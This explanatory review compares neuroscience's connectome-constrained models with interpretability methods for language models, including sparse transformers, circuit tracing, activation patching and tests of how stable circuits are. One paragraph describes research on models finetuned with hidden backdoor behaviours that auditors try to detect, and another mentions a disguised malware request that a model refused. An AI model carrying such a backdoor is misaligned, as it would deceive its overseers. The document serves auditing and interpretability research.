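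For the mouse, the equivalent of changing a digit would be to impose the activity pattern for "left" partway through a "right" trial. If the pattern is the memory, the mouse should then lick left. Daie and colleagues did a crude version of this experiment by stimulating eight neurons. When this biased the mouse in the opposite direction, the stimulated neurons had affected the choice, but the simplest account of what they store was wrong.

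## Comparing an AI model with a constrained network

Unlike a brain, an AI model can be measured completely. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) reports that nearly complete recordings of single neurons existed at the time only for a tiny worm and the zebrafish. All of an AI model's connections are known, so nobody needs a second network to infer them. But people can't tell from its files alone which weights serve a given capability.

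A simpler network with the same capability could help with that. Researchers can work out its circuit and treat the result as a hypothesis about the AI model. The argument has the same four premises, with the AI model in place of the brain, but the evidence for each premise is different.

| Premise | When the target is a brain | When the target is an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The networks share constraints | Anatomy supplies the constraint | The researcher has to choose one |
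| 2. They have learned the same task | The animal's task may differ in small details | Both networks can receive identical inputs |
| 3. Their activity and weights are alike | Recordings are noisy and cover some neurons | All activity and weights are available, but the units need matching first |
| 4. Networks alike in these ways use the same circuit | The support is mostly theoretical | Researchers can test the proposed circuit inside the AI model |

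Premise 1 changes the most when the comparison is applied to an AI model. A network constrained by a fly's connectome shares a real property of the fly's brain. The equivalent constraint for an AI model would be its own wiring, but a network with the same wiring and weights would just be a copy. Researchers instead choose a constraint that makes the second network easier to interpret, usually a property the AI model lacks. In those cases premise 1 is false, so the argument that the two networks share a circuit needs other support.

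### The same function with different weights

Comparing weights, as premise 3 requires, is harder than it looks. A ReLU unit passes on its input if the input is positive and outputs zero otherwise. Suppose it receives x through a weight of 3 and sends its output on through a weight of 2. If x is 1, the result is 6, and if x is −1, the result is 0. A unit with an input weight of 6 and an output weight of 1 gives the same results. For any positive number c,

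a × ReLU(w × x) = (a/c) × ReLU(c × w × x)

Networks that behave identically can therefore have different weight histograms. Suppose every weight in a network with one hidden layer is 1. Drawing a separate c for each hidden unit from a log-normal distribution with a median of 1 makes all the weights log-normal without changing any output. The same rescaling would change the behavior of a spiking unit with a fixed threshold, because doubling its input weights makes it fire more easily and halving its output weights doesn't undo that. A match between weight histograms is therefore even weaker evidence about ReLU networks than about brains.

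The order of the hidden units is arbitrary too. Swapping two units, along with their connections, doesn't change the network's output, and ten units can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways. The order doesn't affect a histogram, but it does affect a comparison that pairs weights by position. In the table, each pair of numbers is a unit's input weight and output weight.

| | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 1, rescaled | Network 2, rescaled |
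|---|---|---|---|---|
| First unit | 3, 2 | −2, 2 | 1, 6 | −1, 4 |
| Second unit | −1, 4 | 6, 1 | −1, 4 | 1, 6 |

The networks contain the same two units in a different order. Their original weights look unrelated, but rescaling every input weight to a size of 1 reveals the match.

Comparing weights therefore requires aligning the networks by putting all units on a common scale and pairing each unit with its counterpart. One way to find the pairs is to give both networks the same inputs and look for units whose activity rises and falls together. Sometimes no such pairing exists. For example, a third network could split the unit with weights 1 and 6 into two units, one with weights 1 and 2 and the other with weights 1 and 4, and still compute the same function.

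Anatomy solves much of this problem for neuroscientists. They can recognize a T4c cell in any fly, so the modellers of the fly's visual system knew which real cells to compare with their model's T4c. But unit 500 in one AI model has no particular relation to unit 500 in another that started from different random weights. Finetuned models are an exception. Training an existing model further usually leaves its units in place, so *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) could compare each neuron of a finetuned model directly with the same neuron in the original.

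### Training a network with very few weights

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI limited the number of connections in their networks (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). They trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, until only about 1 in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. A neuron with so few connections can read from and write to only a few places, which discourages the network from spreading one concept over many neurons.

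They then wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do the task with every other component frozen at its average activity. The choice between keeping and freezing a component is a step function, like a spike, so they trained it with a surrogate gradient.

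The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model (one with almost no zero weights) that predicted code about equally well. Freezing the circuit while leaving the rest intact severely damaged performance.

One circuit closes strings and has 12 components and 9 connections. In the first layer, one neuron responds to either kind of opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where that signal determines the closing mark.

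Another circuit determines whether a list closes with one bracket or, if it is inside another list, with two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far and checks whether the average is above a threshold. The average falls as a list gets longer, so the model should treat a very long nested list as a flat one. Two open brackets among 10 tokens (words or pieces of words) give an average of 0.2, but two among 40 give only 0.05, less than the 0.1 from one bracket among 10. Gao and colleagues confirmed that the complete sparse model makes this mistake, and dense models of similar ability made it too.

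A shared mistake is better evidence of a shared mechanism than shared correct answers are, because training pushes every network towards the correct answers. But the evidence is indirect, since other ways of counting brackets might also fail on long lists.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of comparable ability, and Gao and colleagues think such sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable dense ones. The team chose the three circuits it explained in detail because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day.

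Later work has extended and questioned these results. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse transformers can be interpreted individually, a far larger fraction than in dense models. A LessWrong post, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, replicates the main results but argues that searching for small circuits gives a misleading account of how the sparse model works. If so, the hypothesis could be wrong even about the sparse model, before anyone applies it to a dense one.

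### Bridges to a dense model

A sparse model trained separately might do a task differently from a particular dense model. To link the two, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with a series of bridges. Each bridge has an encoder, which converts the dense model's activity at one point into the sparse model's, and a decoder, which converts it back. They also ran hybrids of the two models, in which a bridge carries the activity from one model to the other partway through, and trained the sparse model to keep the hybrids' outputs close to the dense model's.

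Training rewards the match in activity, so finding it afterwards is not evidence of a shared circuit. The bridges are useful because they let researchers choose a channel they understand in the sparse model and make the corresponding change in the dense model. The decoder is linear, so if raising the channel by 1 corresponds to changing three dense units by 0.5, −1 and 0.25, raising it by 2 doubles each of those changes.

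Gao and colleagues tried this on a four-layer dense model. They gave it text with an opening double quotation mark and shifted the sparse model's quote-type channel towards its value for a single quotation mark. When they applied the corresponding change to the dense model, its probability of writing a single mark rose steeply. In a second test, the model had to write a colon after "while True" and a new line after "return True". Shifting the relevant channel made a colon more likely after "return True", but the effect was weaker.

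The dense model's answer therefore changes with its activity along a direction that corresponds to the sparse channel. This doesn't show that the dense model uses the rest of the sparse circuit. It could compute the type of quotation mark with a hundred scattered neurons and still represent the result along that direction. Gao and colleagues describe these results as preliminary. To reduce the compute needed for larger models, they suggest training a bridged sparse model only on a narrow set of important behaviours, such as deception or refusal.

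*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) splits a dense model's weights into sparse factors, so the method doesn't need a second network.

### Replacing part of the model

At Anthropic, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built a simpler network that copies a model's internal steps as well as its answers. They kept the attention heads and trained a substitute for the MLPs. The substitute is made of features, which are artificial units that ideally each respond to one recognizable concept. A feature reads the model's activity at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. Training minimizes

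loss = sum over layers of (original MLP output − substitute's output)² + penalty for active features

The chosen constraint is the penalty, which keeps most features inactive at any moment. The largest substitute for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, about 88 of them active at each token, and an average reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest substitute for the commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, 235 of them active at each token, and an error of 21.7%.

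The replacement model is the original 18-layer model with its MLPs replaced. It chose the same next token as the original on 50% of a varied set of prompts. The test included only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so easy words didn't inflate the score. The replacement model is still a poor substitute for the original, because it disagreed on half of these tokens.

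The researchers therefore corrected the replacement model separately for each prompt. They added an error term for whatever the features had missed and fixed the attention patterns at their original values. These corrections guarantee that the replacement gives exactly the original's output on that prompt. Suppose an MLP outputs 10 and the features account for 9, so the error term is 1. If a researcher then halves the features' contribution, the replacement predicts 4.5 + 1 = 5.5. The original might also give 5.5, or it might give 9 because another pathway compensates. Researchers can find out which only by disturbing the original too.

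In the corrected version, each feature's input is the sum of the signals that reach it from earlier features, the prompt and the error terms. The researchers draw these signals as a graph, which is their hypothesis about how the original model produced its answer. For 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the graph has one pathway for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 promotes answers ending in 5, and other features promote answers around 92, so together they favour 95.

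To check this, Ameisen and colleagues suppressed features in the original model. It answered 98 without the features for the final 6, and 91 without those for the final 9. The tens digit stayed the same both times, which supports the claim that the pathways are separate. But the graph did not explain both of the new last digits. Adding 9 to itself would give the 8 in 98, but by the same logic, suppressing the features for the 9 should have produced 92.

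In a broader test on 20 prompts, they removed features one at a time and measured how later features changed. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influences shown in the graphs. In another test, they disturbed the replacement and the original in the same way. One layer later, the changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction). The discrepancies grew from layer to layer, so the graphs are less reliable for long chains of effects.

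Some of these checks are easier to pass than they seem. With attention held fixed, a direct connection from feature A to feature B almost guarantees that suppressing A will change B. The informative test is whether suppressing A also changes a feature C that depends on A only through B.

### What the replacement hides

Because the graph holds the attention patterns fixed, it does not show how the model computed them. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced its answer, "B", mainly to a feature for the tokens that follow "(b)". It did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct, which is the main thing a reader would want to know.

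Error terms can also hide a mechanism, because they have outgoing connections in the graph but no incoming ones. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, the model refused a disguised request for malware. Nearly all the nodes for the disguised words were error terms, so the graph couldn't show what had led to the refusal.

The choice of constraint can also change the circuit. The researchers compared their multi-layer substitute with one whose features write only to their own layer. For the pattern "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the single-layer version showed a chain of seven steps, all through features for Copenhagen. The multi-layer substitute replaced this chain with features in the first layer, which makes the graph easier to read. But if the original model strengthens the signal step by step, the simpler graph leaves out part of its mechanism.

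The replacement model also has connections that are the same for every prompt, which Ameisen and colleagues call its "connectome". Some of the strongest connections join features that were never active together in a large sample of text, so they may have no effect in practice. Accounting for how strongly features were active together made the list of connections easier to interpret. As with the fly, the wiring diagram was more useful when combined with activity data, but this diagram describes the replacement model, not the original.

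### Networks with a known circuit

A method can give a convincing but wrong answer for a trained model, and the error can go unnoticed because nobody knows the right answer in advance. Researchers can test the method by planting a known circuit in a network and checking whether the method finds it. Suppose the planted circuit has 10 of the network's 1,000 connections, and the method returns 12 connections, 8 of them correct. It has found 80% of the circuit, but a third of the connections it returned are wrong.

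The researcher can then rescale and reorder the units, as in the ReLU example, and run the method again. These changes don't alter the circuit or the network's function, so the method should give the same answer. A method that ranks connections by the size of their weights would fail this test.

Mineault and colleagues describe programming languages for building small transformer circuits explicitly. They also describe researchers who started from a trained image-recognition network, found neurons in it that detect curves, and used what they had learned to set the weights of a new circuit by hand. The new circuit reproduced the main findings, so their explanation was enough to build a curve detector. However, a hand-built circuit could behave like the trained one but work differently.

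The simulated zebrafish described earlier is the same kind of test. The model that best predicted its activity had the wrong connections, but without a known circuit, that model would have looked like a success.

Researchers can train a model to have a chosen behaviour more easily than a chosen circuit. Shone and Dunlap studied models finetuned to have hidden behaviours such as a backdoor, which makes a model act differently when its input contains a trigger. Comparing the finetuned model's neurons with those in the original model helped an auditor find these behaviours. This kind of test can show whether the auditor found the right behaviour, but not whether the auditor picked out the right neurons, because the circuit formed during training and is not known.

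A network with no trained circuit is also a useful test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose signals seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The analysis had not corrected for the number of places it tested. If it tests 10,000 places and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm, about 10 will seem to respond.

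Méloux and colleagues report that several interpretability methods, including causal ones, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They recommend testing every explanation against explicit alternatives. A method that finds an equally convincing circuit in a random network can't be trusted when it finds one in a trained model.

The comparison could pass both tests and still fail on a large AI model. A planted circuit may be small and separate from the rest of the network, whereas a neuron in a trained model can take part in many behaviours.

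### Neurons as the units of comparison

OpenAI and Anthropic built these simpler networks because the neurons in dense models seemed too hard to interpret. Many of those neurons respond to inputs that look unrelated. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it has to spread each concept over several neurons.

In October 2026, Cammarata argued against this view in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Each neuron has two poles, one for positive activity and one for negative. Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of the poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained.

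Cammarata thinks many neurons look mixed only because their function has grown during training. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata also warns that the percentages depend on which weak activations are included and what counts as one job.

A month later, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in a Llama model responds to two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it adds the word "John". Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. This doesn't rule out neurons that add one concept in one context and an unrelated one in another.

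If an AI model's neurons are interpretable enough, researchers can study the model itself, with no reconstruction error or separate network. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as the features of a sparse autoencoder, a common tool for splitting a model's activity into simpler parts. They used this to trace circuits directly through neurons. But Ameisen and colleagues had found their features substantially more interpretable than neurons on two automated measures, so whether neurons are interpretable enough may depend on the measure and the model.

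Even readable neurons may form circuits too large to understand. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in one model's expert layers, which raised its prediction loss by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) compares 23 models using the same limit on the rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

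Readable neurons do not solve the problem of matching units between models either. Two models may both have a neuron for "John", which would help, but Cammarata found that a single car neuron in a small image model can correspond to several neurons for different kinds of car in a larger one. Artificial features have a similar problem. Ameisen and colleagues looked for a feature that made Claude 3.5 Haiku say "during" and found that none was active on all twelve of their test prompts. Features also seemed to become more specific as the substitute grew. Researchers comparing two models may therefore need to match groups of units.

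Knowing what a neuron does is also different from knowing whether the model relies on it. Shone and Dunlap found that the neurons involved in recalling a fact generally represent related concepts, but that making the model get the fact wrong usually requires changing many of them.

### Whether neuroscience methods help

Mineault and colleagues argue that AI researchers should use more methods from neuroscience. Both fields study complex systems that nobody designed to be easy to understand, and neuroscientists have had decades more practice. Like neuroscientists studying cells, researchers studying artificial networks already vary an input and plot a unit's response, search for the input that activates the unit most, and remove the unit to see what changes. Mineault and colleagues recommend trying methods that AI researchers have rarely used, including those of connectomics, and building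 sparse and modular models that are easier to interpret. OpenAI's sparse transformers, published a year later, are an example of such models.

Theories of the brain can suggest what to look for in AI models. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) started from the theory that only a small part of the brain's activity is available for report and deliberate reasoning. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they present evidence from measurements and interventions that language models have a similar division. The evidence supports a functional similarity, but it does not show that brains and language models use the same circuit.

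Mineault and colleagues themselves make some of the arguments against applying neuroscience's methods to AI models. Much of the neuroscience toolkit exists to handle noisy and incomplete recordings, a problem AI researchers don't have. Some of its most powerful methods analyse recurrent networks and have no clear equivalent for transformers. They also think that AI interpretability may already have absorbed many of neuroscience's insights. They describe influence in the opposite direction as underexplored and likely to benefit neuroscience.

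Connectome-constrained modelling is particularly awkward to apply to AI models because its main purpose is to combine a wiring map with training to estimate what nobody has measured, and an AI model has nothing of that kind to estimate. The controls that neuroscientists developed for it are more useful. For example, training 50 networks with the same fly connectome produced different solutions to the same task. Researchers who train a sparse or replacement model could likewise train several from different starting weights and check whether the same circuit appears each time. If it doesn't, the circuit may come from one training run rather than from the AI model they want to understand.

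## How far circuit tests identify what a language model relies on

Researchers can also intervene on the language model directly, without using a second network. They change one part of its activity at a time, record how the answer changes, and group the parts that affect the answer into a circuit. These tests can show that the model relies on those parts. It is less clear whether other circuits would have passed the same tests, or whether a circuit has much to do with the capability it is named after.

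### Swapping one activation at a time

The basic method is activation patching. Suppose a prompt reads, "Anna has the map and Ben has the key. Who has the map?" A second prompt swaps the names, so the answer changes from Anna to Ben. The researcher runs the model on both prompts and stores its activity, then runs the first prompt again with one component's activity replaced by its value from the second.

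A language model gives every possible next word a score, called a logit. Suppose Anna's logit is 4 points above Ben's on the first prompt and 4 points below it on the second. If replacing one attention head's activity on the first prompt with its activity on the second cuts Anna's lead from 4 points to 1, the swap has covered 3 of the 8 points between the two prompts. Repeating this for every component ranks the components by their effect.

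Patching in this direction tests whether the model needs the component's normal signal. Running the second prompt with a component's activity from the first tests whether that signal is enough to bring back "Anna". Both tests detect only components whose activity differs between the prompts. A component that represents the fact that the text is about two people has the same activity in both, so swapping that activity changes nothing, even if the model couldn't answer without it. As with the fly networks, the measured effect depends on the replacement value.

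Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied models with 234 to 1,188 attention heads and MLP blocks, and with more than 200,000 neurons. To avoid a separate run for each one, they used EAP-IG, a refinement of the edge attribution patching described earlier:

estimated effect = (replacement activity − normal activity) × average gradient

EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs because the gradient at a single point can give a wrong estimate of an activation's effect. Suppose the output stays at zero until an activation reaches 5, then rises by 1 for each further unit. Replacing a normal activation of 4 with 10 therefore raises the output by 5. The gradient at 4 is zero, so an estimate from that point alone would be zero. Between 4 and 10, the gradient is 0 for the first sixth of the way and 1 for the rest, so it averages 5/6. Multiplying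 this average by the activation's change of 6 gives the correct effect of 5.

Researchers find a circuit by keeping the highest-scoring components, or by removing connections one at a time as long as the output hardly changes. The usual final test is to run the model with everything outside the circuit replaced.

### Which box holds the sock

In *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, Oh and Demberg (2026) applied these methods to a capability that resembles working memory. In one example prompt, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. After an instruction to swap the contents of R and S, the model has to name what Box R contains, which is now the sock.

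A mouse in a delay task can't look back at the light after it goes out. A language model's attention heads can use the activity stored for every earlier word, so the model doesn't need continued firing to remember the sock. It still has to account for the swap. It could get the right answer either by updating its record of all the boxes as soon as it reads the instruction, or by leaving the original record unchanged and applying the swap only when the question comes.

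Oh and Demberg first patched the activity at each text position in Gemma 2 9B, using 300 pairs of prompts. Information about the sock travelled directly from the word "sock" to the answer. Information about the boxes affected the answer mainly through positions after the swap instruction. Patching the final colon, where the model has to answer, had a stronger effect than patching the full stop after the instruction. This suggests that the model applies the swap when it answers.

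They then searched for the attention heads involved and found a circuit of 38 out of 672. With the other heads held at their average activity, the model chose the right object 89% of the time, compared with 100% for the full model and 34% for random sets of heads of the same size, which is about what guessing among three objects would give. The model was less confident with only the circuit active, however. The right object's average lead over the alternatives fell from 8.87 points in the full model to 2.76 in the circuit.

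A good score also doesn't show what the heads do. Oh and Demberg suspected that one group of them points to the answer's position in the text. To test this, they ran the model on a second prompt, whose correct answer is the object mentioned first. They then copied only the group's attention pattern, which determines which parts of the text the heads read from, into the run on the original prompt. The original prompt mentions the rabbit first, but the rabbit is not its correct answer. If the heads are pointers, the copied pattern should make the model favour the rabbit. The rabbit's logit rose by 6.79.

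As a control, they copied attention patterns from a prompt with the same layout but different objects. The logit for "egg", one of the new objects, rose by only 0.26. This control was easy to pass because the original prompt contains no egg for the heads to attend to, so the rise for the rabbit is the informative result.

They also tested how the heads find the right position. An attention head compares a query, computed at the current position, with a key at each earlier position, and attends most where they match. Suppose each box and its object share a label, 1 for the rabbit's pair and 2 for the sock's, and the query has label 2. The head should then attend to the sock. Changing the query's label to 1 should make it attend to the rabbit instead, and so should swapping the labels on the keys. Making both changes should leave it attending to the sock, because the query and the sock's keys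 would both have label 1.

The table shows how much each change shifted attention from the original pair to the other one. Each value is the increase in the natural logarithm of the ratio of attention on the other pair to attention on the original. A value of 2.66 means the ratio typically rose about 14-fold.

| Change to the heads | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Query shifted in a random direction | −0.28 | 0.17 |
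| Query relabelled | 2.66 | 0.18 |
| Keys relabelled | 2.08 | 1.20 |
| Both relabelled to match | −0.12 | 0.98 |

The prediction held in Gemma, at least for attention, though the model's answer still shifted somewhat when both changes were made. In Llama, changing the query had almost no effect and the two changes did not cancel, so the location seems to depend mainly on the keys. Yet the Llama circuit performed much like Gemma's on the usual test, with 40 of 1,024 heads scoring 84% against the full model's 99%. The score alone would not have shown that the two models match boxes to objects differently.

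The task is also very simple, with boxes named by single letters and usually one swap. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) reports that retrieving an object by its position in a list explains models' behaviour with two or three pairs but does not generalize to more. It proposes two other mechanisms, one that looks for the pair containing the word in the question and one in which an object carries a pointer to itself. Oh and Demberg got consistent results when they patched text positions in tasks with more boxes and an extra swap, but they note that their circuits may omit backup components.

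### Removing another task's circuit

Randomly chosen attention heads are a weak control, because most of a model's heads may have little to do with any task that uses information from the text. Li and Subramani used a stricter control by comparing each task's circuit with the circuits for other tasks. They studied five models and six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic, completing a sentence with the right name, and answering school science questions.

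Each task's circuit consisted of the components that scored in the top 10% on at least half of 1,000 examples of the task. Setting the circuit's activity to zero usually reduced accuracy on new examples more than doing the same to a random set with the same size and mix of components. On most tasks, then, the models relied on the circuit's components.

But removing a different task's circuit did almost as much damage. The table shows the EAP-IG results for circuits made of either single neurons or whole heads and MLP blocks.

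| | Heads and MLP blocks | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's circuit that recurs in at least half the examples | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost when removing a task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

A second scoring method, RelP, gave a similar contrast, with extra losses of 5.4 and 26.8 points. Circuits made of large components are therefore consistent across examples but hardly specific to their task, while circuits made of neurons are specific but share few neurons between examples. In the one model tested, features from a sparse autoencoder were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent.

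It is therefore misleading to call a set of heads and MLP blocks "the addition circuit" just because addition fails without it. Answering science questions may rely on the same components. Similarly, a game can depend on a transistor in the games-console chip that has no special connection to that game. Deleting such a circuit from a language model to remove one capability would probably damage others.

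Part of the overlap is due to the size of the components. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, including 26 MLP blocks, so the top 10% contains about 23 components. In the Gemma models, MLP blocks made up more than 90% of the circuit. If each of two tasks uses 22 of the 26 blocks, they must share at least 18, however different the tasks are. Each block contains thousands of neurons, and the tasks could use different ones. The result is evidence against circuits described at this level of detail, but it doesn't show whether addition has its own mechanism inside the blocks.

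Addition seems to rely on some components that matter much less to the other tasks. When Li and Subramani removed only the components that were in addition's circuit and not in another task's, addition lost 95% of its accuracy and the other tasks lost 25%. For each of the other five tasks, removing its exclusive components harmed the remaining tasks about as much as the task itself, or more.

They also suggest that overlap may be a sign of good design. A model that can look things up in a text could use the same operation for boxes, names and multiple-choice answers. Oh and Demberg's pointing heads might be a general tool of this kind. Oh and Demberg compared their circuit with random heads rather than with other tasks' circuits, so the comparison can't show whether the circuit is specific to tracking objects.

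### Every explanation of a tiny network

Several circuits may explain the same task, which is a separate problem from specificity (whether one circuit serves several tasks). Méloux and colleagues tested two strategies for explaining a network and counted the circuits in networks small enough to check every candidate, including the XOR network described near the beginning.

The "where-then-what" strategy first finds a circuit that reproduces the behaviour, then works out what its parts compute. In the XOR network, 85 circuits reproduced the behaviour perfectly. Each had about 536 valid interpretations on average, for a total of roughly 45,500 explanations.

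One circuit can have several interpretations. Suppose a neuron's activity is low when both inputs are 0 and high otherwise. The neuron computes "A or B" if high activity stands for 1, and "neither A nor B" if high activity stands for 0. These are arguably the same explanation in different notation, so counting interpretations can exaggerate how much they differ. The 85 circuits are harder to dismiss as differences in notation, because they consist of different parts of the network.

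In the opposite approach, "what-then-where", the researcher starts with an algorithm and looks for a place in the network that carries it out. For XOR, the algorithm might compute "A or B", compute "not both", and answer 1 if both are true. If the inputs are 0 and 1, the answer is 1. Changing the result of the "A or B" step to its value for two zeros should change the answer to 0. A proposed location for that step passes if replacing the network's activity there with its activity for two zeros has the same effect, and if every other such swap also matches the algorithm. Méloux and colleagues found 159 perfect matches across two different algorithms.

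This is the more worrying result, because these explanations passed tests based on interventions, and the two algorithms describe different intermediate computations. XOR has only four possible inputs, so there are few ways to rule out a wrong explanation. A richer task would provide more tests, but larger networks also contain more candidate explanations, and the number of valid ones grew steeply with network size.

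### Circuits that change with the analyst's settings

Researchers can't check every circuit in a language model, so they rely on search methods with adjustable settings. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports that varying several settings at once yields many different circuits in the small language model GPT-2.

Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, measured the effect of one choice, how much to prune. The starting point is a graph of the kind that Ameisen and colleagues draw, which shows how features in a replacement model influence one another on a single prompt. The full graph is too large to read, so the analyst sets one threshold for features and another for connections, and discards whatever falls below them. Parekh pruned each graph with nine pairs of thresholds and gave every connection a stability score:

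stability = number of pruned graphs that contain the connection / number of pruned graphs

The settings have to cut the graph in different ways. If each were only stricter than the last, the connections common to all the resulting graphs would be those of the strictest one. Parekh therefore combined strict feature thresholds with loose connection thresholds, and the reverse. On average, two of the resulting circuits shared only about a third of their combined connections.

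The connections that remained in every setting formed a circuit about 40 times smaller than all the circuits combined. It still carried about 81% of the total connection strength in Gemma 2 2B and 89% in Llama 3.2 1B. Connection strength is a property of the graph, so Parekh also patched the model. Patching the features in the stable circuit moved the output towards another prompt's answer by 19.4 on average, compared with 6.8 for the same number of random features and 34.2 for all the features in the combined circuits.

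This check is useful and takes little compute, but it tests only the pruning. All nine circuits come from the same graph, so any mechanism missing from the replacement model would be missing from all of them. Stability is also a weak guide to a connection's importance. In a smaller analysis with three settings, its rank correlation with the estimated effect of removing a connection was 0.29.

Keeping only the connections that every search finds can discard a mechanism the model needs. Suppose either of two routes, P and Q, is enough for a task, and each search keeps only one of them. If five searches keep P and four keep Q, neither route appears in all nine circuits. Parekh's *The Parliament in the Model* treats unstable connections, which only some searches find, as informative because some may belong to redundant pathways.

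### A common core under different circuits

Two circuits can look different and still do the same thing. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* with a copying task. The model reads a random series of words, later sees part of the series again, and has to supply the word that came next. The researchers divided the words into four bands by their frequency in the training text and added a fifth, mixed condition. They ran three searches per condition in each of five Pythia models, which produced 75 circuits.

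Repeated searches within the same word-frequency band found different circuits. In the largest model, only 21 to 27% of the connections appeared in all three searches. Circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands, but given the variation between searches, this is weak evidence that the models use different circuits for common and rare words.

Makou and colleagues then tested whether the differences mattered. They took the core of connections common to all five conditions and added the connections from one band's circuit. If the additions were specialized, they should have helped that band most. In the largest model, they raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on their own band and 73 on the others. In every model but the smallest, connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy that the core lacked.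 The core alone retained only 14% of the circuit's accuracy in the largest model, as one would expect if different searches keep different but interchangeable routes.

To check that the test could detect a difference between circuits, the researchers built a case where one exists. They trained small transformers to follow a cue that told them either to copy from the prompt or to answer from a memorized table. In six of these models, removing attention heads impaired only the copying, and removing MLPs impaired only the memorized answers. The test found clearly different circuits for the two rules, and the parts specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

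The evidence for "one mechanism" is therefore good on the copying task, though this was a favourable choice because copying requires the same operation whatever the words. A smaller set of tests on making a verb agree with its subject gave similar results. Transfer between circuits was also imperfect. In the largest model, circuits found with more common words scored only 72% when copying rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this to those circuits being smaller, and the pattern did not generally recur in the verb task.

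Their results also show that a circuit's score can depend on which connections the test keeps. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of a selected component, including those the search rejected. Doing this for the strict common core in the largest model raised accuracy by 85 percentage points. Oh and Demberg's 89% comes from keeping whole heads, so it supports the claim that those heads are enough, but not that the particular connections in their diagram are enough.

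Other work also finds that circuits have stable parts and unstable details. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced how a model encodes a concept on 100 prompts. The circuits varied at the edges, but the most predictive features appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) studied models trained to predict steps in proofs. The selected attention heads stayed stable, but the circuits' connections sometimes overlapped no more than they would by chance.

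### Whether an explanation has to be unique

In response to their own result, Méloux and colleagues consider a pragmatic standard that requires only that an explanation predict the network's behaviour and allow people to control it. A claim about reliance can meet this standard without being unique. Makou and colleagues' 75 circuits differed, but removing any one of them left the model with an accuracy below 0.5%, so each of the 75 claims about reliance is correct.

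A circuit that passes the usual tests may be enough for a repair, as with the chip. But it is not sufficient evidence that a model can no longer do something dangerous, because ruling that out requires knowing every route to the behavior, including those that are inactive until another fails.

Agreement across methods and inputs can narrow down the candidate circuits, provided that the methods don't share the same errors. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that when a search was run on 1,000 random subsamples, leaving out neurons on which the runs were split gave smaller and more accurate circuits than a majority vote. Agreement between different methods is harder to obtain. In Li and Subramani's study, the circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, where 1 means identical circuits. The circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks had an overlap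 of 0.56, so a circuit's components depended more on the method than on the task.

Different methods can select different components and still lead to the same conclusion about what circuits do. For the copying task, EAP-IG and Makou and colleagues' main method selected substantially different connections, but neither method's circuits showed a large advantage when tested on their own band. It is safer to claim only what holds under both methods, which here is the absence of separate mechanisms for common and rare words, rather than a list of connections.

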